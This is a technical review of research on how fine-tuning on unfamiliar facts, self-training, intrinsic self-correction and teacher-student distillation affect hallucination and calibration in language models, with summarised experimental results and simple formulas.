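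When the answers to the unknown half of a dataset were replaced with "I don't know", the fine-tuned model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, the change reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22, but it also reduced right answers from 43 to about 36. It also kept longer training from lowering the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

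Both studies used models that are now old, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one. They also counted any wrong answer as a hallucination and did not measure confidence. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring it in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probability of "yes" with whether the model's answer was right. Fine-tuning on factual answers raised accuracy in all seven models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. But AUROC, which measures how well the probability of "yes" separates right answers from wrong ones, fell in six of them. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance.

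Training a seven-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA also lowered its accuracy on unseen trivia questions from 67.2% to 54.6%. Its AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.519, so it lost much of the signal it could have used to decide when to hedge. Some models more often denied being able to answer questions they would have got right, while the larger Qwen models became overconfident and more often claimed to be able to answer questions they got wrong.

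### Habit or interference

Researchers disagree about why learning new facts has this effect. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-1.5B, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). On facts the model already reliably knew, its accuracy rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

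A further experiment tested whether the model had merely picked up a habit of answering, in which case the names of the new subjects should matter little. The model fully learned the countries of made-up places, some with names assembled from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million new facts reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points when the places had realistic names, and by no more than four when they had codes. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew step by step from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

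Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar subjects in overlapping representations. In simplified form, learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

δ = η × A × ρ

where η is the learning rate, A depends only on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap between the representations of the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece because the two names have similar representations. A random code pushes just as hard, but ρ is small.

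This is strong evidence about forgotten facts but much weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered consistently before. A model that still recalls where Milan is can answer without guessing. The habit would show on questions that the model could never answer, which the test did not include. Both explanations may be right, with interference corrupting facts the model had learned and the habit producing answers to questions it could never answer.

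*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) offers some support for each. Errors rose when one type of fact in the training data was entirely new, and this mattered more than the overall share of new facts. The training also weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, so its answers relied more on the surrounding words. An answer that hardly depends on the name is close to a blind guess. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restored much of the attention and reduced the errors.

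The clearest recent evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model the habit of answering beyond its knowledge comes from Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*. They split a few thousand human-written answers to ordinary requests into single claims. For each factual claim, a larger model wrote five questions, and Qwen3-4B, the model they were about to train, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to no more than two contradicted it.

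They then trained the model on three versions of the data. Each version used the same prompts and had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Only the mix of known and unknown claims within the answers was meant to differ. They asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | True claims | Share of claims that were true |
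|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but one refused 214 times and another four times. This resembles what Kang and colleagues found when they placed "I don't know" at random. If the training answers are full of claims that the model doesn't know, a refusal no longer marks the limit of its knowledge. An even mix of known and unknown claims was almost as bad as no known claims, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship. The experiment used only one base model and one source of data, and the answers with only known claims also contained more claims on average. The model that refused most often was more accurate, but it stated fewer true facts in total than either of the others.

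### A guess that passes the filter

In most of these experiments, the unfamiliar answers were correct. When a model is trained on its own accepted outputs, the answers about obscure people are often wrong. These errors should make little difference to the habit of guessing, because a model that doesn't know the answer guesses in the form of the answers it was trained on, and a wrong year has the same form as a correct one.

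The filter's bias toward definite answers can therefore spread beyond the questions it was applied to. In the earlier birth-year example, hedges made up 6.2% of the accepted outputs after one round. If that holds across all the unfamiliar questions in the pool, the model's best blind guess is to hedge 6.2% of the time. It should then do the same for people who were never in the pool, naming a year for almost all of them.

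It matters more that the model wrote the answer itself. PaLM 2-S took many passes to learn facts that it had never produced, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. A sampled guess already has a reasonable probability, and the model should need far less training to reproduce it reliably, so stopping early would give less protection.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) supports this concern, though its result seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues. It found that training on known data made models overconfident, while training on unknown data improved their calibration. When Llama 3 8B was trained on science questions it could already answer, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until right and wrong answers both averaged above 85% confidence. With unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together, and confidence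 separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 for known questions.

These were multiple-choice questions with correct labels, so the models could not abstain, and they learned something true from the unknown examples. Training on accepted guesses lacks that benefit. In Wang and colleagues' proposed training method, an example counts as known if the model's loss on the target answer is low. Many of the model's own guesses would pass this test despite being false. If low loss is what allows confidence to rise faster than accuracy, training on a guess would raise confidence as quickly as training on a known fact, even though the model doesn't know the answer. Their experiments don't test this directly.

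Training on accepted guesses may do less harm than this suggests. The small updates should disturb neighbouring facts less than new information does. The zero-gradient argument also implies that an accepted guess should strengthen the habit of guessing only if the filter or sampling method has made definite answers more common in the training data than in the model's own output.

Becker and colleagues tested FLAME, a method proposed by Lin and colleagues in 2024 that comes close to training on unchecked guesses. It replaces the human-written answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers, without checking them. In biographies written by the resulting Qwen3-4B model, 34.0% of claims were true, compared with 36.0% after training on the human-written answers. On a broader set of 500 subjects, about half of them without a Wikipedia page, the shares were 73.0% and 76.6%. When Becker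 and colleagues removed claims that Wikipedia did not support from the training data, the shares rose to 42.3% and 80.1%. Training on unchecked answers therefore did not help, but it did little additional damage. FLAME had no filter that favoured assured answers, and it ran for only one round.

### When a model's own text reduces errors

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models trained on their own text made fewer errors than models trained on reference text. This is the strongest evidence against the simple view that training on a model's own text makes it less accurate. The experiments used three chat models, each with seven billion parameters, on three tasks: writing biographies, summarising the plots of books and films, and defining medical terms. For each subject in the training set, the model wrote ten texts, and another model split them into single claims.

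The experimenters filtered these claims in two ways. An external filter kept a claim if a reference document, usually from Wikipedia, supported it. An internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing a text). They also kept some claims at random for comparison. For any given subject, each version of the training data had the same number of claims. The table gives the percentage of the models' claims about new subjects that the reference documents supported.

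| Task and model | No fine-tuning | Reference text | Own text, random | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
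| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

The model's own text with the internal filter did best in all nine cases, beating reference text by 12 to 37 percentage points. The external filter never did better, although it produced training data with fewer errors. For Llama 2 on plots, the two filters differed by only 0.1 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

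These results fit the account of a learned habit better than they first appear to. Reference text is true, but it contains details the model doesn't know, and training on them encourages the model to state details it doesn't know when it writes about other subjects. Applying a probe to the reference text as well raised the share of supported claims by six to 30 points. (For Llama 2 on biographies, the probe rejected every claim, so there was no model trained on filtered reference text to test.) The claims that only the internal filter accepted also tended to be shorter and less detailed than those that only the external filter accepted, whereas a grader that favored detail would have selected longer, more detailed claims.

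The effects of training on one task carried over to others. After Mistral trained on its own plot summaries with the internal filter, 68.6% of the claims in its biographies were supported, up from 29.6%, and it declined to write 44.5% of the biographies. Plot summaries could hardly have taught it facts about the people in the biographies. It more likely learned to leave out what it was unsure of, much as a model trained on guesses would learn to make up details it didn't know.

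Part of the improvement comes from the model saying less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about ten, and it declined to write 29% of them, up from 1%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the change, from about 19 true and 44 false claims per biography to about eight true and two or three false ones. This is probably better for someone who wants to rely on the answer, but the model has become less informative.

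The results with random selection are harder to reconcile with the idea that accepted guesses do harm. Models trained on randomly chosen claims from their own text did better than models without fine-tuning in all nine cases, and better than models trained on reference text in six. But the filters still affected the random version, because the experimenters kept the training texts equal in length by limiting every version to the smallest number of claims that survived any filter. A subject with no surviving claims got a refusal. This limit probably explains why models trained on reference text, which had plenty of true claims, still refused up to 40% of the biographies. The random version also included short answers and refusals where the model knew little, so it does not show what happens when a model trains on everything it wrote.

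The internal filter also needed some outside information. The experimenters trained each probe on claims about 151 to 250 separate subjects, with labels from the reference documents. A loop with no way to check facts would not have even this small set of labels.

### The questions and the filter

Whether a model's own text helps or harms depends first on how many of the training questions it can answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* acknowledges that its method requires models to know something about the subjects. The method might teach a model that knew nothing about them to abstain, but it could not produce useful answers. By the formula from Gekhman and colleagues, new facts did more harm than good when they made up over 47% of the examples that the model had learned. That exact figure comes from one model trained on correct answers, but for a model as weak on facts as Qwen-2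 0.5B, the share of new facts would be far higher.

The choice of questions can change this share, even for the same model. In the ordinary requests that Becker and colleagues used, 79.4% of the factual claims counted as known to Qwen3-4B. A pool that mixes familiar geography with the birth years of minor officials may look mostly answerable on average, but if every birth year is a guess, the model can learn to guess whenever somebody asks for one.

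The filter then has to remove claims the model is unsure of, and may have to remove nearly all of them, because in the biography experiment, data with equal numbers of known and unknown claims produced almost the same share of errors as data with only unknown ones. A filter based on consistent recall or a trained probe can remove many uncertain claims, but it will still accept an error that the model repeats every time. A grader that prefers definite answers tends to keep uncertain claims. If it were used on questions about little-known people, almost every example in a small model's training set would give an exact date for an unfamiliar name.

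## Why asking the model to check itself is unreliable

A developer who wants to keep uncertain claims out of the training data could first ask the model to check its own answers. Usually, the model answers a question, writes a critique of the answer, and then answers again with the critique in the prompt. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information, tools or labels. It needs no training and only two extra model calls per round, so it fits easily between the sampling and filtering steps of a self-training loop.

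### Fixed answers and spoiled answers

Revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. Its value depends on the fix rate f, which is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the spoil rate s, which is the share of right answers that become wrong. If the model starts with accuracy p, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × f − p × s

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and revision fixes 10% of its errors and spoils 15% of its right answers. It fixes 6 of its 60 wrong answers and spoils 6 of its 40 right ones, so its accuracy is still 40%. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 20% gains 5 points, while one that starts at 80% loses 10 because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

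A large number of changed answers is not evidence that the critique worked. Suppose a model gives the right birth year in 10% of its samples, and revising an answer is equivalent to drawing a new sample. Out of 100 questions, revision would fix 9 of the 90 wrong answers and spoil 9 of the 10 right ones, so accuracy would stay at 10%.

A model can also notice that its answer is wrong without knowing the right one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that rejects its wrong answer and picks another at random has a one-in-three chance of being right. If the question asks for a birth year and there are 50 plausible years, the chance is about 2%. The model may correctly reject 1923 and replace it with 1931, which is also wrong. Fix rates from multiple-choice tests therefore probably overstate how often models correct wrong names and dates.

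### Early gains that came from outside

Some early studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if it was wrong. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so the spoil rate was zero. With this rule and up to two rounds of revision, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Without it, the same model fell to 38.1% after one round and recovered only to 41.8% after two.

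Random guessing would produce much of the gain seen with the answer key. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a wrong first answer leaves four. Guessing at random among those four, without repeats and stopping at the right one, would fix half of the errors within two attempts. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

Guessing helps much less when there are no options to choose from. Huang and colleagues also had the models answer 100 HotpotQA questions from memory. These questions require combining several facts. Even when the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 rose only from 26% to 29%, so it fixed 3 of its 74 errors. Without the key, it fell to 25%. GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% with the key, but without it stayed at 49% after one round and fell to 43% after two. With so few questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

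Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using a given set of concepts. With the prompts from an earlier study, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the revision prompt explained the task better than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

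*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 and found the same two flaws in several prominent studies. It concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting its own answers in general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as writing a sentence that contains five required words. The difficulty lay mainly in the critique, since models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback.

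### Where revision helps in newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on several kinds of task. One is a puzzle in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Another consists of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning. The table gives accuracy before and after revision. The paper reports changed answers as shares of all questions, so the fix rate is the share that went from wrong to right divided by the share wrong at first, and the spoil rate is the share that went from right to wrong divided by the share right at first.

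| Model | Puzzle accuracy | Puzzles fixed | Puzzles spoiled | Exam accuracy | Exam answers fixed | Exam answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
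| Gemini Pro (version 3 for puzzles, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On the puzzles, revision corrected at least half of the wrong answers and spoiled almost none of the right ones. On the exam, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers when they revised. Their accuracy still rose, because few of their original answers were right. Claude Haiku's revisions look much like fresh attempts. At 11% accuracy, fresh attempts would correct 11% of the wrong answers and spoil 89% of the right ones.

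Low starting accuracy also makes the exam results hard to interpret. With six options, for instance, random guessing would get about 17% right, and four of the models started below that, so changing their answers at random would raise their scores on average. Of the five models, only DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite had gains that could be clearly distinguished from chance.

Stav and colleagues looked more closely at 23 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. They had two other models rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each kind without outside information. Revision tended to help more where verification was easier, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two orders matched exactly). It also helped more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives where and by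 10.1 on counting objects. It fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport and by 4.3 on film recommendations.

Some of these gains may again come from what the first prompt left out. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no facts about the task, but on the short-answer reasoning tasks the first prompt asked only for a brief answer, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. For the variable puzzles, only the revision prompt told the model to check every condition in turn. The exam is a fairer test because its first prompt already asked for detailed reasoning, and the gains there were 1.2 to 7 points.

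They also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computing time. In the older experiments by Huang and colleagues, a majority vote over nine answers got 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model got 83.0% with the same number of responses. Voting has its own problems as a source of training data, but it is the obvious comparison for a method that calls the model several times.

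A model asked to review its answer can also change it almost regardless of whether it needs changing. Codenames is a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku replaced it in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. It did not do this in the other games, so this behavior depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

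*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that a model can sometimes correct an error without finding it. On difficult grade-school math problems, a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them. Across three models, detection rates ranged from 10% to 82% and did not predict correction rates. All three models were worse at correcting an error when they were told where it was. A model could correct an error it hadn't detected by trying the problem again and happening to do better, but the experiment does not show that this happened.

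The same paper claims that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. But with 500 problems per model, DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected five, so three more corrections would have removed the difference. DeepSeek's corrections add about one percentage point of accuracy, which it would lose by changing just over 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 could lose almost 14% of its right answers before it was worse off.

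### Why recalled facts are a hard case

One condition in a puzzle from Stav and colleagues requires that variable 17 is true or variable 18 is false. If the proposed solution makes variable 17 false and variable 18 true, the condition fails. The model can detect this by comparing two lines in the prompt, without any knowledge of the world, though it may still make a mistake.

When a model answers that Edmond Thorailler was born in 1923, the prompt contains nothing to check the date against, so the model's critique relies on the same parameters that produced the date. The generation-verification gap is near zero on factual questions, which suggests that the critique adds little. Ownership bias also makes a chat model more likely to approve its own answer.

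Breaking an answer into parts and checking each one helps with some factual questions. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a model asked to name politicians born in New York may list someone born elsewhere, yet give the correct birthplace when asked about that person separately. This works because the model has learned the fact but failed to use it when writing the list. A single birth date can't be broken into smaller parts, so checking it means asking the model the same question it has already answered wrongly.

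Self-critique can catch slightly more errors in a longer text, because there are more details that can contradict each other. If the dates in a biography imply that a notary qualified at the age of three, the model can find the contradiction without knowing anything about him. But it can remove the contradiction by changing either date, and the new version may be consistent and still invented. A filter that judges plausibility would then be more likely to accept the revised biography than the original. This is an inference, as none of the experiments above tested biographies.

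Revision could still be useful if it made the model withdraw answers it can't correct. Suppose a model gives 10 right and 90 wrong birth years, and revision turns 20% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones into "I don't know". Accuracy falls from 10% to 8%, but the number of false statements falls from 90 to 63. That might be a good tradeoff for training data.

The published tests measure how well revision replaces wrong answers with right ones, but most could not measure how often it would replace an invented date with an admission of ignorance. Their multiple-choice prompts required the model to pick an option, and Stav and colleagues left refusals out of their results.

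### Confidence over repeated rounds

When a model revises the same answer several times, its confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model answer MMLU questions, comment on their answers and revise them over several rounds. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, generally rose over the rounds. High-confidence answers were correct less often in the fifth round than in the first.

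With simple prompts, Llama 2's accuracy fell steadily. The reasoning model's accuracy fell at first and then rose, but its calibration did not improve with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to reduce ECE, especially in Llama 2. Fine-tuning also improved Llama 2's calibration, so overconfidence tends to rise but does not always do so.

The paper also tested when to apply temperature scaling, but its conclusions conflict. The abstract recommends recalibrating after every round, while the introduction, results and conclusion report that ECE is lowest when calibration is applied once, after all revisions. The detailed results support calibrating once at the end. In Llama 2, calibrating only at the start or after every round left ECE well above that of revision without calibration.

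Huang and colleagues suggest that each round of revision shifts the model's confidence, which undoes an earlier calibration. In a self-training loop, a temperature fitted before revision may therefore not suit the revised answers.

### The case for an intrinsic ability

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results to the wording of the prompts. It argues that asking a model to "find problems" pushes it to change its answer whether or not the answer is wrong. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. It switched to a tropical forest when asked to find problems with this answer, but kept the field when asked to verify whether the response gave the most appropriate answer.

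They recommend neutral prompts and a sampling temperature of zero, so that the model always writes its most probable token. The table shows average accuracy on mathematics, science, commonsense and other questions.

| Model | Before revision | After "find problems" prompt | After neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
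| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The prompt's wording clearly matters, since the biased prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by almost 12 points and the neutral one didn't lower it. But the neutral prompt raised accuracy by only about one point in each model, so its main effect was to keep revision from lowering accuracy.

Liu and colleagues explain the gains from revision as a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One of their comparisons fits this explanation. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonsenseQA questions without reasoning, it got 75.35% right, and a revision that put the reasoning before the verdict raised this to 75.92%. It also got 75.92% when it reasoned in its first answer and made no revision. If revision helps by adding reasoning, it should help little with a birth year, which the model either remembers or doesn't.

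The reported gains from revision were also larger in bigger models from the Qwen2.5 family. On mathematics and logic, neutral revision raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 73.7% to 85.4%, but the 3-billion-parameter model's only from 80.6% to 81.2%. The larger model had started behind the smaller one, even on grade-school mathematics. Its first answers therefore probably lost marks for an avoidable reason, such as their format, and revision recovered those marks. The comparison gives little reason to expect much from revision in a small model.

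The strongest result for factual questions is on HotpotQA, where revision raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 31% to 47%. Huang and colleagues had found losses on the same benchmark, but in their experiment the models had to answer from memory. The later experiment may have supplied supporting text, which would have given the models something else to check against. That would also explain why GPT-4 got 88% right before any revision, compared with 49% in the earlier experiment.

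### Falling uncertainty and correction

Another defence comes from studying many rounds of self-correction. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, to make its answers less toxic or less biased. Its uncertainty fell, and its performance improved and then settled, after about six rounds on average for removing toxic language. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of sampled responses varied for free text, and by the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions. They argue that the instructions activate moral concepts inside the model, which reduce uncertainty and stabilise its performance.

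In the tests on social bias and on harmful requests, the improvement came from a better first prompt rather than from revision, as in the writing task that Huang and colleagues had repeated. Performance peaked in the first round and did not change afterwards. That round only added the instruction to the original question, so the model had no earlier answer to revise.

Convergence by itself is also weak evidence of correction. If the fix and spoil rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy always approaches

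p* = f / (f + s)

from any starting point. With the rates from the first example, 10% and 15%, a model that starts at 80% falls to 70%, then to 62.5%, and finally settles at 40%. With a fix rate of 2% it would settle at about 12%. In both cases the performance is perfectly stable in the end.

In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers gave Zephyr immoral instructions in every round, and its internal state also converged, but towards toxicity. Repeated instructions moved the model to a stable state in both cases, so the improvement came from the content of the instructions. A request to be accurate does not give the model the missing birth date.

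Uncertainty did not closely track performance either. Performance stopped improving while uncertainty was still falling. Part of that fall could come from repetition, because each round adds the earlier answers to the prompt. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu and colleagues note that writing a verdict after its reasons is close to copying, which models do with very high confidence. A model that has written "1923" in four rounds may give it almost all the probability in the fifth simply because the year is already in the prompt.

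In the convergence experiments, calibration error did fall along with uncertainty. An earlier version of the work, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), suggests that this happened because the model was underconfident to begin with, so becoming more confident brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The same change would increase the error in an overconfident model such as Qwen3-1.7B, which had 96% confidence and 57% accuracy on trivia.

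Both versions leave out reasoning tasks because whether self-correction works on them is disputed, and neither tests recalled facts. Toxicity is often visible in the wording of a response, so a model can recognise and remove it using the text alone. Falling uncertainty is evidence of correction only if the answers also become more accurate. For names and dates, somebody has to check the answers against a source to establish that.

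### Small models with an outside verifier

Revision has worked much better when models get reliable outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers with code interpreters, proof checkers or search engines. They also concluded that fine-tuning on large amounts of feedback can make self-correction work, but many of the methods they reviewed needed more than 100,000 examples, often written by a stronger model.

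Few of these studies used small models. The representative studies in the survey that checked facts by web search used models of at least 70 billion parameters. Baldur, which repaired mathematical proofs using messages from a proof checker, used models of eight and 62 billion parameters. Another method used GPT-Neo 1.3B on mathematics and other tasks, with feedback based on correct answers or other outside signals. Kamoi and colleagues consider this an unfair test of self-correction, because the model that corrected the answers had received stronger training than the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*.

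When a small model lacks a fact, the kind of feedback it gets matters as much as the feedback's reliability. If an answer key only rejects a wrong date, such as 1923, the model has to guess again. GPT-3.5 fixed 3 of 74 errors on HotpotQA when told only that its answers were wrong. This kind of verifier is more useful for discarding answers than for repairing them. A search engine can return a passage with the right date, which the model then only has to copy. But as Kamoi and colleagues point out, developers could put that passage in the first prompt, and the model might then not make the error.

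## When a larger teacher protects calibration, and when it does not

A larger model is another outside source of information for a small one. In distillation, developers train a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher may have learned a birth year that the student has not. Unlike an answer key, it can also indicate how uncertain that year is. Whether the student learns this uncertainty along with the year depends on the form of the teacher's answers.

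### Soft and hard targets

Soft targets give the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while hard targets give it a single token, often the teacher's top choice.

Suppose that the teacher gives 1923 a probability of 50%, 1911 a probability of 30% and 1931 a probability of 20%, and that each year is a single token. If the student's probabilities for the three years are q₁, q₂ and q₃, its loss with soft targets is

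L = −0.5 ln q₁ − 0.3 ln q₂ − 0.2 ln q₃

This loss is smallest when the student also has 50%, 30% and 20%. If the student trains only on the teacher's top choice, the loss is

L = −ln q₁

which keeps falling until 1923 has 100%.

Each training step changes a year's raw score in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. A student that starts with a probability of one third for each year moves towards 1923 whether it trains on the soft targets or the top choice. Once it gives 1923 a probability of 50%, the soft targets no longer change that year's score, but the top choice still raises it in proportion to the remaining gap of 0.5.

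If the teacher is well calibrated, its first choice is right on half of the questions like this one. Both students give that choice when they write their most probable answer, so both are right half of the time, and a test of accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The student with soft targets is 50% confident, while the other is nearly 100% confident and therefore overconfident by about 50 percentage points.

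Hard targets are common because many developers have no access to the teacher's probabilities. As *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) explains, the best teachers are often closed commercial models, and running any large teacher throughout training is expensive. Developers therefore have the teacher write answers once and fine-tune the student on that text.

Such text can still reflect the teacher's uncertainty if the teacher samples its answers at random. Out of 100 sampled answers to the question above, about 50 would give 1923, 30 would give 1911 and 20 would give 1931, and a student trained on all of them would learn roughly the same spread as from soft targets. Training for several passes on a single answer per question can remove this spread, as it can in self-training. A low sampling temperature or a filter that keeps only the teacher's most frequent answer can also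 remove it.

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma* reports that mixing hard and soft targets improves performance, and offers a theory of why either kind alone can fall short. But the best mixture for performance may not be the best for calibration. If half of the training weight in the example went to the soft targets and half to the teacher's top choice, the student would learn to give 1923 a probability of 75%, which is 25 points too high.

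### Calibration on the next token

The clearest measurement of this difference comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They mainly wanted to predict how well a student will model text for a given amount of computing, but they also tested calibration. They trained teachers of several sizes on English web text and distilled them into students with 198 million parameters. Some students learned from the teacher's full distribution and others from its top choice.

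A model's confidence at each position in a text was the probability of its most likely next token, and the prediction counted as right if that token came next in the actual text. The teachers were very well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.004 and 0.006. Students trained on the teacher's full distribution also had a low ECE. Students trained on the teacher's top choice were overconfident, though less so when the teacher was larger.

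More training widened the difference. The first students trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly four billion tokens in total. When Busbridge and colleagues increased the total to 128 billion, ECE fell for the students trained on soft targets and rose for those trained on the top choice. Extra data could not correct the second group because it only made them match the wrong target more closely.

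Both groups had learned to match their training targets. When the experimenters counted a prediction as right if it matched the teacher's top choice, the students trained on top choices were well calibrated, and the others looked underconfident. When a student in the first group was 90% confident in a token, there was roughly a 90% chance that the teacher would choose the same token, which is different from a 90% chance that the token is right.

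A larger teacher can produce a worse student, even with soft targets. Improving the teacher beyond some point made students worse at predicting text, an effect known as the capacity gap. The students' confident predictions matched the teacher's well, but their less certain predictions became underconfident as the teachers grew. Saving storage by keeping only the most likely tokens from the teacher's distribution also harmed students, unless they trained on real text as well.

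These results apply only partly to factual answers. The loss pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities whatever the token, so that effect extends to birth years. The low calibration errors do not necessarily carry over, because a prediction counted as right if it matched the web page, whether or not the page was true, and most tokens on a web page are ordinary words. If names and dates made up 1% of the tokens, and a student were overconfident by 50 percentage points on all of them, they would add at most 0.005 to its ECE. That is about as large as the teachers' entire calibration error, so a low average could hide serious overconfidence about facts.

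Busbridge and colleagues used TriviaQA to test ability but did not measure calibration on its answers. Their teachers were also base models, trained only to predict text, whereas developers mostly use chat models as teachers for question answering. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruction tuning made chat models much less well calibrated than their base versions.

### A teacher that is itself overconfident

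Soft targets from an overconfident teacher can make the student overconfident too. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, measured this on algebra problems with five answer options. Their teacher was a Qwen2.5 chat model with seven billion parameters, and their student was DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter classifier that chooses an option without writing any text.

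They also trained a probe to predict the right option from the teacher's hidden states. They then distilled the student from the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe of the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
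| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

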